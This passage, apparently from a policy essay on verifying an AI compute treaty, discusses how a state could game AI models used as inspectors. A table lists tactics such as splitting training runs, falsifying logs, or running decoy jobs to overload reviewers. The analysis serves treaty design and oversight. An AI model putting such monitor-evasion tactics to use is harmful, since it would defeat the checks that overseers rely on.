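Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The algorithm game*, describe gaming and the countermoves that designers make against it. They find that the law encourages some of this behaviour and discourages some, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy. Cofone and Strandburg discuss the four gaming strategies that Bambauer and Zarsky identify. Random draws work against only some of them:

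| Strategy | What X might do | Does the draw help? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Train in an undeclared data centre | No, because no inspector reads those records |
| Altered conduct | Split a training run into jobs that A considers harmless | Yes, if other models recognise the pattern |
| Altered input | Falsify its logs in a way that A misses | Yes, if other models notice, but meters and network taps may help more |
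| Obfuscation | Run many innocent jobs that look like violations | No, because every model may flag them |

Obfuscation could also overload the human reviewers. If X ran 99 innocent lookalikes for every real violation, flagging every job in the group would catch the violations, but 99 out of 100 flags would be false. The reviewers would have to examine every flagged job, or the treaty would have to limit how many such jobs X may run.

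The values that Bambauer and Zarsky list support different choices about whether to seal the pool. Sealing it probably makes verdicts more accurate when X is guilty, but it stops an honest X from finding the models' mistakes. Sealing may be fairer if the states are unequal, because a state with more chips and engineers can do more with its copies of an open pool. An open pool also affects efficiency, because X spends money on studying the models and both states spend money on replacing them. But it gives X more autonomy, because an honest X can plan lawful research close to the limit without fearing an unexpected accusation.

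The states should focus on preventing changes that make X's conduct look different without making it more lawful. If X learns that every inspector will flag a training run above the limit, and so stops the run before it exceeds the limit, Y has no reason to object.
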